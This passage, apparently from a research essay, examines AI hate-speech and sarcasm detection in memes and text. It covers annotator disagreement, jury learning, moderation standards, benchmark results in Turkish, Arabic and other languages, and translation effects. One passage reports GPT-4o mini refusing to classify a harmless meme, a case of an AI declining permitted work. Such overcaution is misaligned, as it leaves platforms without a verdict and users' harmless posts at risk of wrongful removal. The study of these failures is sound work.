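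That difference depends heavily on two languages, isiZulu and English. In isiZulu, the majority-vote model scored 21.0 and the grouped one 89.7. Labelling every isiZulu post neutral would score about 23, so the majority-vote model seems to have learned almost nothing. Hidden disagreement can't explain this, since the annotators were unanimous on 81% of the posts. The English majority-vote model scored 47.4, almost exactly what it would get by never flagging anything. Without these two languages, the average advantage falls from 12.7 points to 6.3. In seven of the 13 languages, there were also so few annotators that each formed their own group.

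Belay and colleagues scored every model against the majority label, so their result suggests that learning each person's views separately can help a model predict the majority. It doesn't show that the model represents minority views any better. *Dealing with Disagreements* likewise reports that models of individual annotators matched or beat ordinary models on seven tasks.

### What the irony competition found

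The 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition scored models on how well they predicted disagreement. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* reports results for MultiPICo's irony labels and the English sarcasm ratings, neither of which covers images or hate speech.

Predicting individuals' judgments of irony proved very hard. The winning system was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for a baseline that always gave the most common answer. No other team did significantly better than the baseline. Results were better for sarcasm, where the winner's predictions were off by an average of 16% of the rating scale's length, compared with 24% for the baseline.

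The models also did better at predicting the spread of irony labels. The winner's average distance from the true spread was 0.422, where 0 is perfect, against 0.518 for the baseline, and most teams that entered beat the baseline. So the models could partly predict how divided people would be about a reply, but were much less able to predict who would be on which side. A platform could use the first ability to send divisive posts to human reviewers, but it would need the second to predict what a particular group, such as Irish Methodists, would think.

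Sorensen and Choi describe the winning system in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025). They gave a language model as many of an annotator's earlier labels as would fit and had it predict that annotator's label for a new text. The earlier labels improved its predictions, while age, gender and similar information made a negligible difference. The second-place system, which Ignatev and colleagues present in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), used ten earlier examples from each annotator. One team with a smaller model found that knowing annotators' nationality and ethnicity improved its predictions, but its error on individual irony judgments was still 31.1%.

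All the annotators in the competition's test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test predictions about people who had never labelled anything. A platform needs such predictions to know how a country will react to a meme.

Even with a perfect prediction, a platform would have to decide what to do with the post. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) reject the perspectivist approach for moderation in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, arguing that each post needs a single decision. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), from the competition's previous edition, takes nearly the opposite view and calls it "obviously inappropriate" to train on aggregated labels in subjective tasks. The two positions can be reconciled, because a model can learn from separate judgments and a platform can still apply one rule to its predictions. For example, the platform could remove a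 post if the model predicts that most members of the targeted group would call it hateful, but it would then have to defend that rule.

### Choosing a jury

Jury learning makes the choice of rule for resolving disagreement part of the system. Gordon and colleagues trained a model on 107,620 comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280. Much as a film recommender does, the model predicts how a particular annotator would rate a comment nobody has rated, using the comment's text, the annotator's past ratings and details such as the annotator's race, gender and politics.

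The person running the system then fills twelve seats, such as six women and six men. The software repeatedly draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their votes and reports the verdict of the median jury. It also shows how many of the juries agreed, and can find the smallest change to the seats that would reverse the outcome. For the spoons post, giving Methodists four of the twelve seats instead of three would raise the average share of jurors voting "hateful" from 49% to 53%.

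The model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for the standard classifier. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given only the groups each person belonged to had an error of 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from information about the individual, which fits what Sorensen and Choi found for irony and sarcasm. A model of a single "Irish view" would leave out many of the individual differences that lead Irish people to disagree.

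Gordon and colleagues also asked volunteer moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries. The 16 who gave usable answers chose 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as the original dataset implied, and 31.5 times as many non-binary ones. These juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments, so the choice of jury has practical consequences. We can't say whether the new verdicts were better, because that depends on whose judgment should count.

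The jury metaphor also makes the system sound more democratic than it is. Real jurors hear the evidence and argue about it, but none of these jurors has seen the post. The operator can also fill seats only with kinds of people who are in the dataset, so if it includes no Irish Methodists, their views can't count.

### Whose standard should govern

Gordon and colleagues argue that whoever builds a classifier should decide openly whose judgments it follows. For a post that crosses borders, the main candidates are the author's community, the people it targets, the people who see it, and local law.

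The author's community is often best at working out what a post means because it knows the slang, the running jokes and the local news. But that knowledge doesn't make it a fair judge of whether the post is acceptable. Landlords who regularly accuse Methodists of stealing would understand the spoons post and might see nothing wrong with it.

The targeted group has more at stake and may notice things that others miss. Gordon and colleagues give the example of LGBTQ+ people judging transphobic comments, and suggest changing the jury to suit the subject. In their sample code, women get six of the twelve seats if a tweet contains "#metoo". Sarcasm makes this harder because the platform has to know the target before it can choose the jury. For the two-buttons meme, it would have to decide whether to seat Armenians or Turks, which depends on the question that divided the Oversight Board.

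A viewer's standard is appealing because viewers are the ones who have to put up with the post, and because a platform can hide something in one country while showing it in another. But the members of the Methodist church saw the spoons post in a screenshot and weren't the audience its author had in mind. National law is at least public, and courts can review how officials apply it. Platforms generally have to obey it, but it leaves a lot undecided. Mike Ward's jokes didn't break Quebec's discrimination law, but that doesn't mean every platform should host them. Some countries' laws also do more to protect the government or the majority religion than to protect minorities.

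The best argument for a single global rule is that it protects people where they are least popular. A Methodist in a town that despises Methodists would have the same protection as a Methodist anywhere else. A global rule also gives the platform a reason to refuse when a government or an angry majority wants an exception. Users have only one text to learn and challenge, and a meme doesn't become acceptable when someone reposts it from across a border. But the people who write a global rule bring assumptions from where they live. If they are mostly Americans, they may write it as if everyone shared American ideas about which groups need protection.

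Local standards make more sense when the same words have different effects in different places. A reviewer outside Germany might leave up the meme about New Year in Cologne but remove a harmless German joke because it contains an alarming word. People can also reasonably object on democratic grounds if a foreign company decides what they may joke about without giving them a say.

Following local norms could permit hostility to a minority. In the invented vote, a local majority rule would leave the spoons post up in Canada, although five of the six Canadian Methodists called it hateful. The more common a prejudice is, the more normal an attack will seem to most local annotators, so local majorities would protect people least where they most need it. Giving extra weight to the targeted group would help in Canada, but it would do little in a country where members of the group are afraid to identify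 themselves, because the platform might not find any to ask.

Much of the case for local standards is about what posts mean, while much of the case for a global rule is about what people may say. A platform could therefore ask local readers to interpret a post about a group, then apply the same rule everywhere. For example, German reviewers would explain the Cologne meme, and the platform would use the global rule to decide whether people may accuse refugees in general of sexual violence.

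This seems better than leaving the whole decision to either side, but it doesn't help when a group is vulnerable in one country and powerful in another, unless the rule takes that into account. Local readers who share a prejudice may also describe an attack as harmless fun, so the platform would need some readers from the groups the post might be attacking.

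## How models handle hateful and harmless sarcasm

Platforms receive too many posts to ask local readers about each one, so a model usually makes the first decision, and often the only one. Sarcasm can mislead any of these models, sometimes into missing a hateful post and sometimes into flagging a harmless one.

### How a model reaches a verdict

A fine-tuned text classifier starts as a general language model, such as Google's BERT, trained on a large amount of ordinary text. Developers then train it further on thousands of posts labeled, for example, "hateful" or "not hateful". The classifier splits a post into words and fragments of words, represents each as a list of numbers, adjusts those numbers to fit the surrounding words, and turns the result into a single score. The labels come without reasons, so the classifier learns whatever distinguishes the two groups of posts. If most of the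 hateful posts contain slurs, threats or open contempt, it will mainly learn to detect those. It could easily miss "Do rent to Methodists. Nobody needs that many spoons", which contains none of them. It could also easily flag a post that quotes a bigot to make fun of him, since the quote may contain all three.

An image-and-text classifier also turns the picture into numbers, and its designers have to choose how to combine them with the numbers for the text. The simplest way is to score the caption and the picture separately and average the scores. This fails on a caption that praises a minority's honesty over a photo of a pickpocket. Neither is hateful on its own, so both scores are low, and so is their average. Other designs pass the words and the regions of the picture through the same network, so the word "honest" can change how the network represents the hand in somebody's pocket.

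In *Dynamic Gated Cross-Modal Fusion with Sarcastic-aware Contrastive Regularization for Multimodal Sarcasm Detection*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a classifier to detect sarcasm rather than hate. It learns how much weight to give the text and the image in each post, and its training includes a penalty based on how similar the two are. If *s* is that similarity, from −1 to 1, and *m* is a fixed margin, the penalty is max(0, *m* − *s*) for a sincere post and max(0, *s* + *m*) for a sarcastic one. The classifier therefore learns to represent text and image as similar in sincere posts and dissimilar in sarcastic ones. This suits the meme about Swiss punctuality, where caption and photo clash. But a clash shows only that a post may be ironic, and a hate speech detector must also identify the target of the irony.

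A prompted vision-language model gets no extra training for the task, only written instructions, which usually include a definition of hate speech. *FBHM* (Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026), for example, used a definition much like Facebook's and asked for one of two answers, "hateful" or "not-hateful". Such models have a lot of general knowledge, probably including the cliché about Swiss trains. But without labelled examples, they have to guess what the writer of the instructions would count as hateful.

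Models can identify everything in a picture and still miss the joke. *Humor in Pixels* (Ryan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a comic in which a rocket is taking off and may hit Santa Claus. OpenAI's GPT-4o recognised both but explained the joke as Santa hijacking the rocket. That study was about humour in general, but *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar mistake on a hateful meme about a family trip in Mexico. Qwen2-7B, a small model, described the meme accurately but missed its cruel irony.

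The opposite mistake is to judge a joke hateful just because it touches on race or religion. In Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025), *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, the model classified a satirical meme about white guilt as hateful because it supposedly belittled accountability. GPT-4o mini also refused to judge some memes, including a harmless one using a popular picture of Leonardo DiCaprio laughing. A refusal leaves the platform without a verdict, and a platform that treated refusals as "hateful" would remove that meme. All these examples come from older models, so they illustrate the kinds of mistake rather than how often current models make them.

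### One caption, two pictures

The best-known test of whether a model uses both halves of a meme is the Hateful Memes dataset, which Facebook's researchers released in 2020. Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, explain the idea with the caption "love the way you smell today". Over a photo of a skunk it is an insult, and over a photo of roses it is a compliment. The version with roses is a benign confounder, a harmless meme that differs from a hateful one only in its image or only in its caption. (The skunk is merely rude. The researchers didn't want to print a real hateful example so prominently.)

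To make the dataset, annotators took memes from public social media groups in the United States and rebuilt them on stock photos. They left out memes with slurs, which a text classifier could catch without looking at the picture. For each meme that other annotators judged hateful, they then looked for a new image or a new caption that would make it harmless. The result was 10,000 memes. The test set has this composition:

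| Type of meme | Share |
|---|---|
| Hateful only when image and caption are read together | 40% |
| Hateful because of the image or the caption alone | 10% |
| Harmless, with a hateful meme's caption and a new image | 20% |
| Harmless, with a hateful meme's image and a new caption | 20% |
| Other harmless memes | 10% |

A text-only classifier must assign the same label to the skunk and roses memes because they share a caption, so it gets one of them wrong. If every reused caption has its own hateful partner in the test set, such a classifier can label at most 80% of the memes correctly. BERT, which used only the text, scored 62.8%, and the image-only classifiers scored about 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Averaging separate scores for text and image brought almost no improvement (63.2%). The best classifier that processed the two together reached 69.5%. Trained people agreed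 with the official labels on 84.7% of the memes.

According to *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020), the organisers of the competition built on the dataset made the test harder by adding harmless memes. They chose these memes because VisualBERT, one of the better classifiers at the time, had misclassified them.

Scores have risen a lot since then. In *Learn Before You Judge*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model from 2025, in three stages and reported a score of 83.5%. The next table compares this with other results.

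| Model | Accuracy on Hateful Memes |
|---|---|
| BERT, text only (2020) | 62.8% |
| Best image-and-text classifier in the original study (2020) | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, prompted | 63.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned on the labels | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, three-stage training | 83.5% |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 74.2% |
| Trained people | 84.7% |

The dataset has more than one test set, so small differences between studies mean little. Still, the best trained model now performs about as well as people, but the same model does barely better than the 2020 text-only classifier when it is given only a prompt.

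That success may not carry over to other memes. In *Small Cues, Big Consequences*, Sharma and Patil (2026) trained four classifiers to detect hate in memes about LGBTQ+ people, then tested them on Hateful Memes. The best one scored 76.9% on the kind of memes it was trained on but 61.1% on Hateful Memes. A fine-tuned classifier learns its annotators' habits and the typical jokes in its training collection along with whatever it learns about hate, and a high score doesn't show how much each contributed.

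### Adding sarcasm to hate speech

To measure how sarcasm affects a hate speech detector, we need posts labeled for both hate and sarcasm. Hateful Memes has no sarcasm labels, and Sharma and Patil's own dataset labels some memes for hate and different ones for sarcasm. Metin and Keküllüoğlu's *SarcasTraps*, which appeared in October 2026, has both labels on the same posts. It contains 479 text-only Turkish entries about Greeks, Jews and Israelis, or immigrants and refugees.

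One of the hateful sarcastic entries was posted in a discussion about Syrians "invading" a beach. The writer pretends to take the Syrians' side with what is, read literally, a plea for kindness: they are our brothers, they're tired from the war, and shouldn't they enjoy the beach a little?

Metin and Keküllüoğlu fine-tuned two language models, BERTurk (a Turkish BERT) and XLM-RoBERTa (a multilingual model), separately on two existing Turkish datasets, SU-HS (10,932 training posts) and one by Mayda and colleagues (9,051). They trained each of the four resulting classifiers five times and averaged the results to account for randomness in training. They also gave the entries to two prompted models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, using a Turkish prompt that defined hate speech but didn't mention sarcasm. Every model received the discussion title along with the entry.

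| Model | Recall, not sarcastic | Recall, sarcastic | Precision, not sarcastic | Precision, sarcastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTurk, SU-HS | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| BERTurk, Mayda | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, SU-HS | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, Mayda | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.53 |

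The fine-tuned classifiers caught between two-thirds and four-fifths of the plain hate but only 29% to 40% of the sarcastic hate. The unfamiliar website doesn't explain the gap, since their F1 scores on the entries without sarcasm (0.74 to 0.83) were in roughly the same range as on test posts from their own datasets (0.68 to 0.87). The classifiers often missed mock approval and implied threats. All four missed 41 of the 94 hateful sarcastic entries, and all 20 training runs missed 23 of those, so simply retraining the classifiers wouldn't help.

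The prompted models caught most of the sarcastic hate, but their precision fell. The published scores are enough to work out the actual counts. GPT-4.1's recall of 0.819 on 94 entries means that it caught 77. Its precision of 0.566 means that those 77 were 56.6% of everything it flagged, so it flagged 136 sarcastic entries, and 59 of them were harmless. The same method gives its results for the other entries:

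| Entries | Total | Flagged by GPT-4.1 | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful and sarcastic | 94 | 77 | 82% |
| Only sarcastic | 107 | 59 | 55% |
| Only hateful | 154 | 152 | 99% |
| Neither | 124 | 32 | 26% |

GPT-4.1's false-positive rate was about 26% on entries without sarcasm and 55% on entries with it. Llama's rose from 42% to 60%. Many of the harmless entries that the two models flagged were sarcastic comments on politics.

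Sarcasm made both GPT-4.1 and BERTurk trained on SU-HS much worse at telling hateful entries from harmless ones. GPT-4.1 flagged 82% of the hateful sarcasm and 55% of the harmless sarcasm, a gap of 27 points. BERTurk flagged 37% and about 15%, a gap of 23. Without sarcasm, the gaps were 73 points for GPT-4.1 and 64 for BERTurk. GPT-4.1 classified 62% of sarcastic entries correctly, and two of the four fine-tuned classifiers came within about a point of that. Labelling every entry harmless would have scored 53%. Most of GPT-4.1's higher recall seems to come from flagging more entries of both kinds, so the results don't really support the conclusion that prompted models understand sarcastic hate and are just a bit too cautious.

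The study is small, with only 107 sarcastic, harmless entries. Given sampling error alone, GPT-4.1's true false-positive rate on such entries could be anywhere from about 46% to 64%. The sarcastic entries also aren't rewrites of the plain ones, so the two groups may differ in subject, or in how hard they are to judge for reasons other than sarcasm. A better experiment would compare plain and sarcastic versions of the same opinion.

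The instructions may also matter, because Metin and Keküllüoğlu told their annotators to work out what a sarcastic entry meant before judging it but didn't tell the models to do so. Both prompted models, Llama-3.3 (2024) and GPT-4.1 (2025), were also old by the time the study appeared.

### When hateful sarcasm is rare

Nearly half of the sarcastic entries in *SarcasTraps* are hateful, but the share on an ordinary platform must be much lower. Nobody knows how low, but suppose that 1% of sarcastic posts are hateful and that the models flag the same shares of hateful and harmless posts as before. The table shows the results for 10,000 sarcastic posts, of which 100 are hateful.

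| | GPT-4.1 | BERTurk, SU-HS |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts flagged | 82 | 37 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 5,459 | about 1,440 |
| Precision | 1.5% | 2.5% |

GPT-4.1's precision falls from 57% to 1.5%. A person checking the flagged posts would read about 68 for each hateful one. If the platform removed flagged posts automatically, it would delete more than half of all harmless sarcasm. With BERTurk, it would delete much less harmless sarcasm but leave up 63 of the 100 hateful posts.

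The result doesn't depend much on the assumption that 1% of sarcastic posts are hateful. If 10% were, GPT-4.1's precision would still be only 14%. For half of its flags to be correct at the 1% rate, with the same recall, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 55% to about 0.8%.

These figures are probably too pessimistic in one respect, because the harmless entries in *SarcasTraps* come from discussions likely to attract hostility. A model should be less likely to wrongly flag a sarcastic remark about the weather. To get a realistic estimate, researchers would have to run a model on a random sample of sarcastic posts and have people check what it flagged.

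### The same mistakes in memes

Bhaskar and colleagues found both kinds of error in English memes. They designed 500 basic memes around 25 devices, such as mock sympathy or a clash between caption and picture. They made ten versions of each by changing only the group it mentions, so the same joke is made about Muslims, Jews, women, men and so on. They used 4,500 of the 5,000 memes as a test set, two-thirds of which is hateful.

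Models that did reasonably well on Hateful Memes did badly here. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model fine-tuned on Hateful Memes, scored a macro-F1 of 74 on that dataset but only 46 on this one. GPT-5-mini, which was prompted, fell from 74 to 50. Random guessing would score about 49. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 58%, lower than the 67% that labeling every meme hateful would achieve.

The hateful memes that models failed to flag included some that state a tolerant opinion and then take it back. In one, a person insists that we mustn't be against a certain group, and the next line adds that it's opposite day. Others presented contempt as compassion. Models also flagged harmless memes, including ironic praise of a group and counterspeech, which pushes back against hate and often has to mention it. For example, a meme mocking people who hate immigrants contains both "hate" and "immigrants". GPT-4.1-mini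 and GPT-5-mini made these errors, as did the smaller models.

Many of the 25 devices have nothing to do with irony, so the overall scores don't measure how well models handle it. The researchers also wrote the memes to target weaknesses they already knew about, so a score near chance doesn't mean that GPT-5-mini gets half of all ordinary memes wrong. They conclude that models rely on superficial patterns learned from older datasets. This seems plausible for the fine-tuned models, but GPT-5-mini wasn't fine-tuned in this study and did just as badly, so there must be another cause as well.

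### Attempts at a remedy

Metin and Keküllüoğlu cite *When Sarcasm Hurts* (2023), in which Simona Frenda, Viviana Patti and Paolo Rosso found that giving a detector information about irony and sarcasm can improve its detection of abuse, especially indirect abuse.

By itself, though, knowing that a post is sarcastic does little to help a model decide whether it is hateful. In *SarcasTraps*, 47% of the sarcastic entries were hateful, compared with 55% of the rest. Knowing about the sarcasm would be useful mainly as a warning not to take the words literally, and the model would still have to work out the intended meaning. A cautious model could even respond by flagging more harmless jokes.

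A more direct approach would be to have the model restate the post in plain language and then judge the restatement. The beach entry might become "Syrians have no business enjoying our beaches." Researchers could also write the restatements themselves and give them to the fine-tuned classifiers. If recall returned to its usual level, the classifiers' problem would be interpreting the sarcasm. If it didn't, they would also be failing to recognise hostility when it is stated openly.

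Missing knowledge is another possible cause. Xu and colleagues had AI agents look up each training meme's references on Wikipedia, then write down what the text conveys, what the image conveys and what the two mean together. They trained their model first to produce these notes and then to classify memes as hateful or not. In a third stage, they trained it further on the memes for which its predictions were least certain.

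Accuracy on Hateful Memes was 75.6% with the second stage alone and 81.9% with both stages. In the full version, the first stage raised accuracy from 80.4% to 83.5%. But the first-stage material also included each meme's label and the group it attacked, so some of the gain may come from extra training on the answers rather than from the facts looked up on Wikipedia. Training on the same notes without those facts would separate the two effects. The study tested hateful memes in general, so we don't know how much of the improvement was on ironic ones.

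In Bhaskar and colleagues' study, adding 32 labelled memes to the prompt helped only a little. GPT-5-mini's macro-F1 rose from 50 to 53, and GPT-4.1-mini's rose from 52 to 55.

The researchers had more success with steering, which changes a model's internal calculations without retraining it. A model processes a meme in layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next. Steering adds a fixed list to each one:

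new output of a layer = old output + *c* × *α* × *v*

Here *v* is the list for that layer, *α* is its strength, and *c* is an overall setting the researchers can turn up or down. They learned *v* and *α* from 500 memes based on 50 of the original designs. Training pushed the model towards both the right label and the answer it would have given after seeing 32 examples.

Steering raised the macro-F1 of the ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B from 46 to 73, while a common form of light fine-tuning on the same 500 memes raised it by less than a point. The gain depended heavily on the model. Pixtral, another open model, went from 42 to 58, and InternVL-3.5 only from 47 to 52. With steering, models missed fewer "opposite day" memes and wrongly flagged less counterspeech, but they still had difficulty with subtle ironic reversals and long ironic jokes.

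Qwen may not have learned much about memes in general, since its score on Hateful Memes rose by just 1.5 points (from 68.3 to 69.8). The 500 training memes used the same 25 devices and ten groups as the test memes, so steering may mostly have taught the model how this particular dataset works. A test on devices left out of the training would help settle this. Steering also requires access to a model's internal numbers, so outside researchers can't use it on GPT-5-mini.

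### What newer models can do

Some tests include models from 2026, but none of these tests combines hate with sarcasm. Guo and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to detect sarcasm in tweets with images, and it was right 71% of the time on the first version of the dataset and 73% on the second. Their fine-tuned classifier scored 93% and 90%. The second version has fewer accidental clues to the right answer, and a text-only BERT scored 77% on it, down from 84% on the first. Some of the fine-tuned models' lead on the first version therefore comes from clues that a prompted model had no chance to learn.

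Sharma and Patil tested four prompted models on 354 memes about COVID-19, labelled as harmful or harmless. The harmful label covers more than hate speech, and the memes are not necessarily ironic.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, prompted | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 69.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 68.4% |
| Kimi K2.6, prompted | 61.8% |
| Sharma and Patil's fine-tuned classifier | 88.0% |

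The classifier had learned from the dataset's labels what its annotators counted as harmful. The prompted models had only a definition of harmful content: anything that "causes harm or has the potential to cause harm". That could cover many jokes about a pandemic, so part of the gap may reflect a vague prompt rather than a failure to understand the memes. A more detailed rule made human annotators far more consistent in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, and it might do the same for models.

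As of early December, nobody seems to have published tests of the models released in late 2026, such as GPT-6 and Gemini 4, on hateful memes or hateful sarcasm. Older models' results are a poor basis for guessing how these would do, since the scores of the four in the table span 17 points on the same memes with the same prompt. Running the 479 entries of *SarcasTraps* through a current model would cost little, and Metin and Keküllüoğlu share them with academic researchers on request.

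## Why accuracy falls in other languages and cultures

Most hateful meme datasets are in English, and models usually do worse in other languages. There are at least four possible causes. Take the German version of the meme about New Year in Cologne, which only the German annotators considered hateful. A model could get it wrong in four ways:

| Cause | What happens with the Cologne meme | What would fix it |
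|---|---|---|
| Failure to read the text in the image | The model misreads the caption printed on the picture | The caption as typed text |
| Weak grasp of the language or dialect | It gets the letters right but misunderstands the German | More training in German, or a good translation |
| Missing cultural knowledge | It understands the sentence but doesn't connect it with the assaults of 2015 | A note about the events |
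| Agreement with another culture's norms | It recognises the accusation but doesn't count it as hate speech | German annotators' labels, or a rule that covers such accusations |

Researchers can use the last column to test for each cause. For example, if typing out the caption corrects the verdict, the model had misread the caption in the image. Few studies test for more than one cause, so we mostly have to guess the cause from the pattern of errors. A platform that guesses wrong could pay for better translation when its model already interprets the joke correctly but judges its acceptability differently from local people.

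### Arabic jokes as text, images and video

Sharshar and colleagues compared English and Arabic in three media for *Harm or Humor*, which appeared in March 2026. As before, the subject is harmful humour in general. Seven volunteers labelled every joke in both languages and sorted the harmful ones into explicit (such as swearing or graphic pictures) and implicit. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with false-positive rates worked out from the published accuracy and label counts:

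| GPT-5.2 | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Text: recall of explicit harm | 90.4% | 85.6% |
| Text: recall of implicit harm | 87.9% | 71.9% |
| Text: false-positive rate | about 8% | about 12% |
| Images: recall of explicit harm | 88.5% | 47.4% |
| Images: recall of implicit harm | 49.7% | 42.0% |
| Images: false-positive rate | about 14% | about 8% |

In Arabic, GPT-5.2 missed more harmful typed jokes and also flagged more safe ones. On images it missed more harmful ones in Arabic but flagged fewer safe ones, so its threshold for flagging anything may have been higher. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because it would be odd for a higher threshold alone to cause a 41-point drop on swearing and graphic pictures but only an 8-point drop on hidden insults.

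Sharshar and colleagues warn that a single global threshold would leave too much harmful Arabic content up. Their warning fits the image results better than the text results. Arabic text already has a higher rate of false alarms, and a lower threshold would add to it.

Accuracy is a poor measure of how far performance falls, because 38% of the English images are harmful, compared with 67% of the Arabic ones. LLaVA-NeXT, an open model, labeled every image safe in both languages, yet its accuracy fell from 61.8% in English to 33.5% in Arabic. Labeling every Arabic image harmful would give an accuracy of 66.5%, higher than that of GPT-5.2 (60.6%) and every other model in the comparison except Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (70.2%).

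Explicit harm makes up 56% of the harmful images in Arabic and 18% in English, which should make the Arabic ones easier to catch. But GPT-5.2 caught 45% of the harmful Arabic images, and it would have caught 71% if it had recognised each kind of harm as often as it did in English.

The imbalance is even greater for video. Of the 1,202 clips, 86% are harmful, so calling every clip harmful would be more accurate than the best of the six models, GPT-5 Pro, which was right 69.4% of the time.

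Sharshar and colleagues also report a macro-F1 of 80.2% for GPT-5 Pro on video, which is impossible at that accuracy. The highest it could reach is about 63%, if the model passed all 165 safe clips and made all its mistakes on harmful ones. That would give an F1 of about 78% for harmful clips and 47% for safe ones. The published figure is almost certainly the F1 for harmful clips alone. Recalculating that score from each model's accuracy and recall gives a result within a point of the published figure for five of the six models, and within about two points for GPT-5 Pro. Flagging every clip as harmful would score 93% on this measure, far above any of the models.

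GPT-5 Pro scored 84.1% on English clips and 73.5% on Arabic ones. The drop is probably real, because harmful clips are more common in the Arabic set (92% against 84%), which should have raised its score there. But only 25 Arabic clips are safe, which is too few to measure false alarms. GPT-5 Pro also received no sound, so it could understand spoken jokes only from the picture and any text on screen.

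A third set of clips is meant to be understandable without language. GPT-5 Pro scored 79.3% on these, between its English and Arabic scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70.6%, lower than its 78.4% in Arabic. Language can't explain the mistakes on these clips, though understanding them may still depend on knowing how people in a particular place behave.

### Reading the caption

GPT-5.2's recall of explicit harm in English was about the same for typed jokes and images, but in Arabic it fell from 86% for typed jokes to 47% for images. The model therefore seems to recognise typed Arabic insults but may often fail to read similar ones in images, which could explain why it missed so much explicit harm in Arabic memes. Sharshar and colleagues give a similar explanation for weaker models such as Qwen2-VL, which caught explicit and implicit harm in Arabic images about equally rarely.

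However, GPT-5.2 caught far less implicit harm in images than in text in both languages, so Arabic script can't be the main difficulty with implicit harm.

This evidence is indirect because the typed jokes are not the same as the jokes in the memes. The explicit part of a meme may also be something in the picture, such as a weapon, rather than text. Giving GPT-5.2 the Arabic captions as typed text would be a much better test.

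Bui and colleagues ran that test on the 300 memes of *Multi3Hate*, which cover hate speech in general and have captions in five languages. They showed each meme to five large vision-language models, first as a picture alone and then with the caption also typed into the prompt. The table shows how often three of the models matched the American annotators' labels.

| Model and caption language | Picture only | Picture and typed caption |
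|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, Hindi | 58.2% | 64.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, Mandarin | 55.7% | 65.3% |
| InternVL2, Hindi | 48.4% | 59.1% |
| GPT-4o, Hindi | 69.7% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4o, Mandarin | 71.3% | 72.9% |

Giving the two open models typed captions raised their scores by 6 to 11 points, so they must have been misreading a good deal of the Hindi and Mandarin. GPT-4o gained less than 2 points and, from the picture alone, matched the American labels on 75.8% of the English versions, so misreading accounts for only a small part of its shortfall in Hindi. All these models date from 2024. The captions were added with software at the top or bottom of each picture, and handwriting or stylised lettering could be harder to read.

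Kmainasi and colleagues provide evidence from real Arabic memes, which people had posted on four social media platforms. GPT-5 caught 28% of the hateful ones. A small Arabic text classifier that received only the words that ordinary text-recognition software had extracted from the pictures caught 60%. The classifier had trained on the dataset's labels, so this isn't a fair contest. But the words must have been legible enough to be useful, at least in these memes. (The researchers had discarded any in which the software found no text.)

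Kmainasi and colleagues also looked at hateful memes that Gemini 2.5 Pro had classified as not hateful. The model generally read the dialect and identified the picture correctly, but then treated an attack on a sect, a religion or women as humour or satire. Typing out the caption therefore wouldn't help a model like this.

### The penalty for translating

Translating everything into English may not help a detector that works best in English, because translation can itself reduce accuracy. In *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested seven vision-language models on hateful memes in Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish, using Google Translate to put each caption into the other languages. They found that every model did best with the original captions.

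One of their examples is an Arabic meme in which two partners are quarrelling and one says to the other, in English translation, "You made me hate girls." Arabic speakers would take this as exaggerated frustration, like saying that somebody has put you off dating. The English version contains the word "hate" next to a word for a protected group, and the model classified it as hate speech.

The translator made no obvious mistake here, unlike the Brazilian tool that turned "prisoner" into "president". An English speaker reading the line in a meme about a couple arguing would probably also recognize the exaggeration. But the translation made the joke look like hate speech to a model that relies too much on English keywords. Some models relied on keywords in the same way when they flagged memes mocking people who hate immigrants. Better translation might help a little, but a model that gave more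 weight to the quarrel would help more.

Translation can also hide hate. Wang and colleagues report that Bengali captions often lost subtle signs of sarcasm when translated into English, so they looked harmless and the models didn't flag them. If a translation turns a sarcastic meme's mock praise into sincere praise, it could remove the only evidence that the writer didn't mean it. Wang and colleagues don't say how often translation caused either kind of mistake.

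Pairs of native speakers rated samples of 50 translated captions on a four-point scale. For preservation of meaning, translations into English averaged 4.00 from German, 3.75 from Arabic, 3.00 from Bengali and 2.89 from Spanish. The high score for Arabic fits the example of the quarrelling couple, because a translation can preserve a sentence's meaning and still make a classifier more likely to misjudge it.

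The experiment may overstate how much accuracy falls. Wang and colleagues translated the captions but not the writing inside the pictures, so a model could receive an English caption with a picture containing Arabic text. This avoided the errors that come with rebuilding images, but the mismatch may have lowered the models' accuracy. A platform that translated all the text might get more accurate results.

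### Instructions in the local language

Another possible remedy is to write the model's instructions in the language of the meme. Wang and colleagues say that this significantly improves detection, but their averages only partly support this claim. The table shows each model's average F1 over the six languages. The examples in the last two columns are one meme for each label, which native speakers chose as typical of local memes.

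| Model | English prompt, no examples | Local prompt, no examples | English prompt, with examples | Local prompt, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.7 | 67.1 | 66.6 | 68.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.1 | 55.3 | 65.7 | 65.6 |
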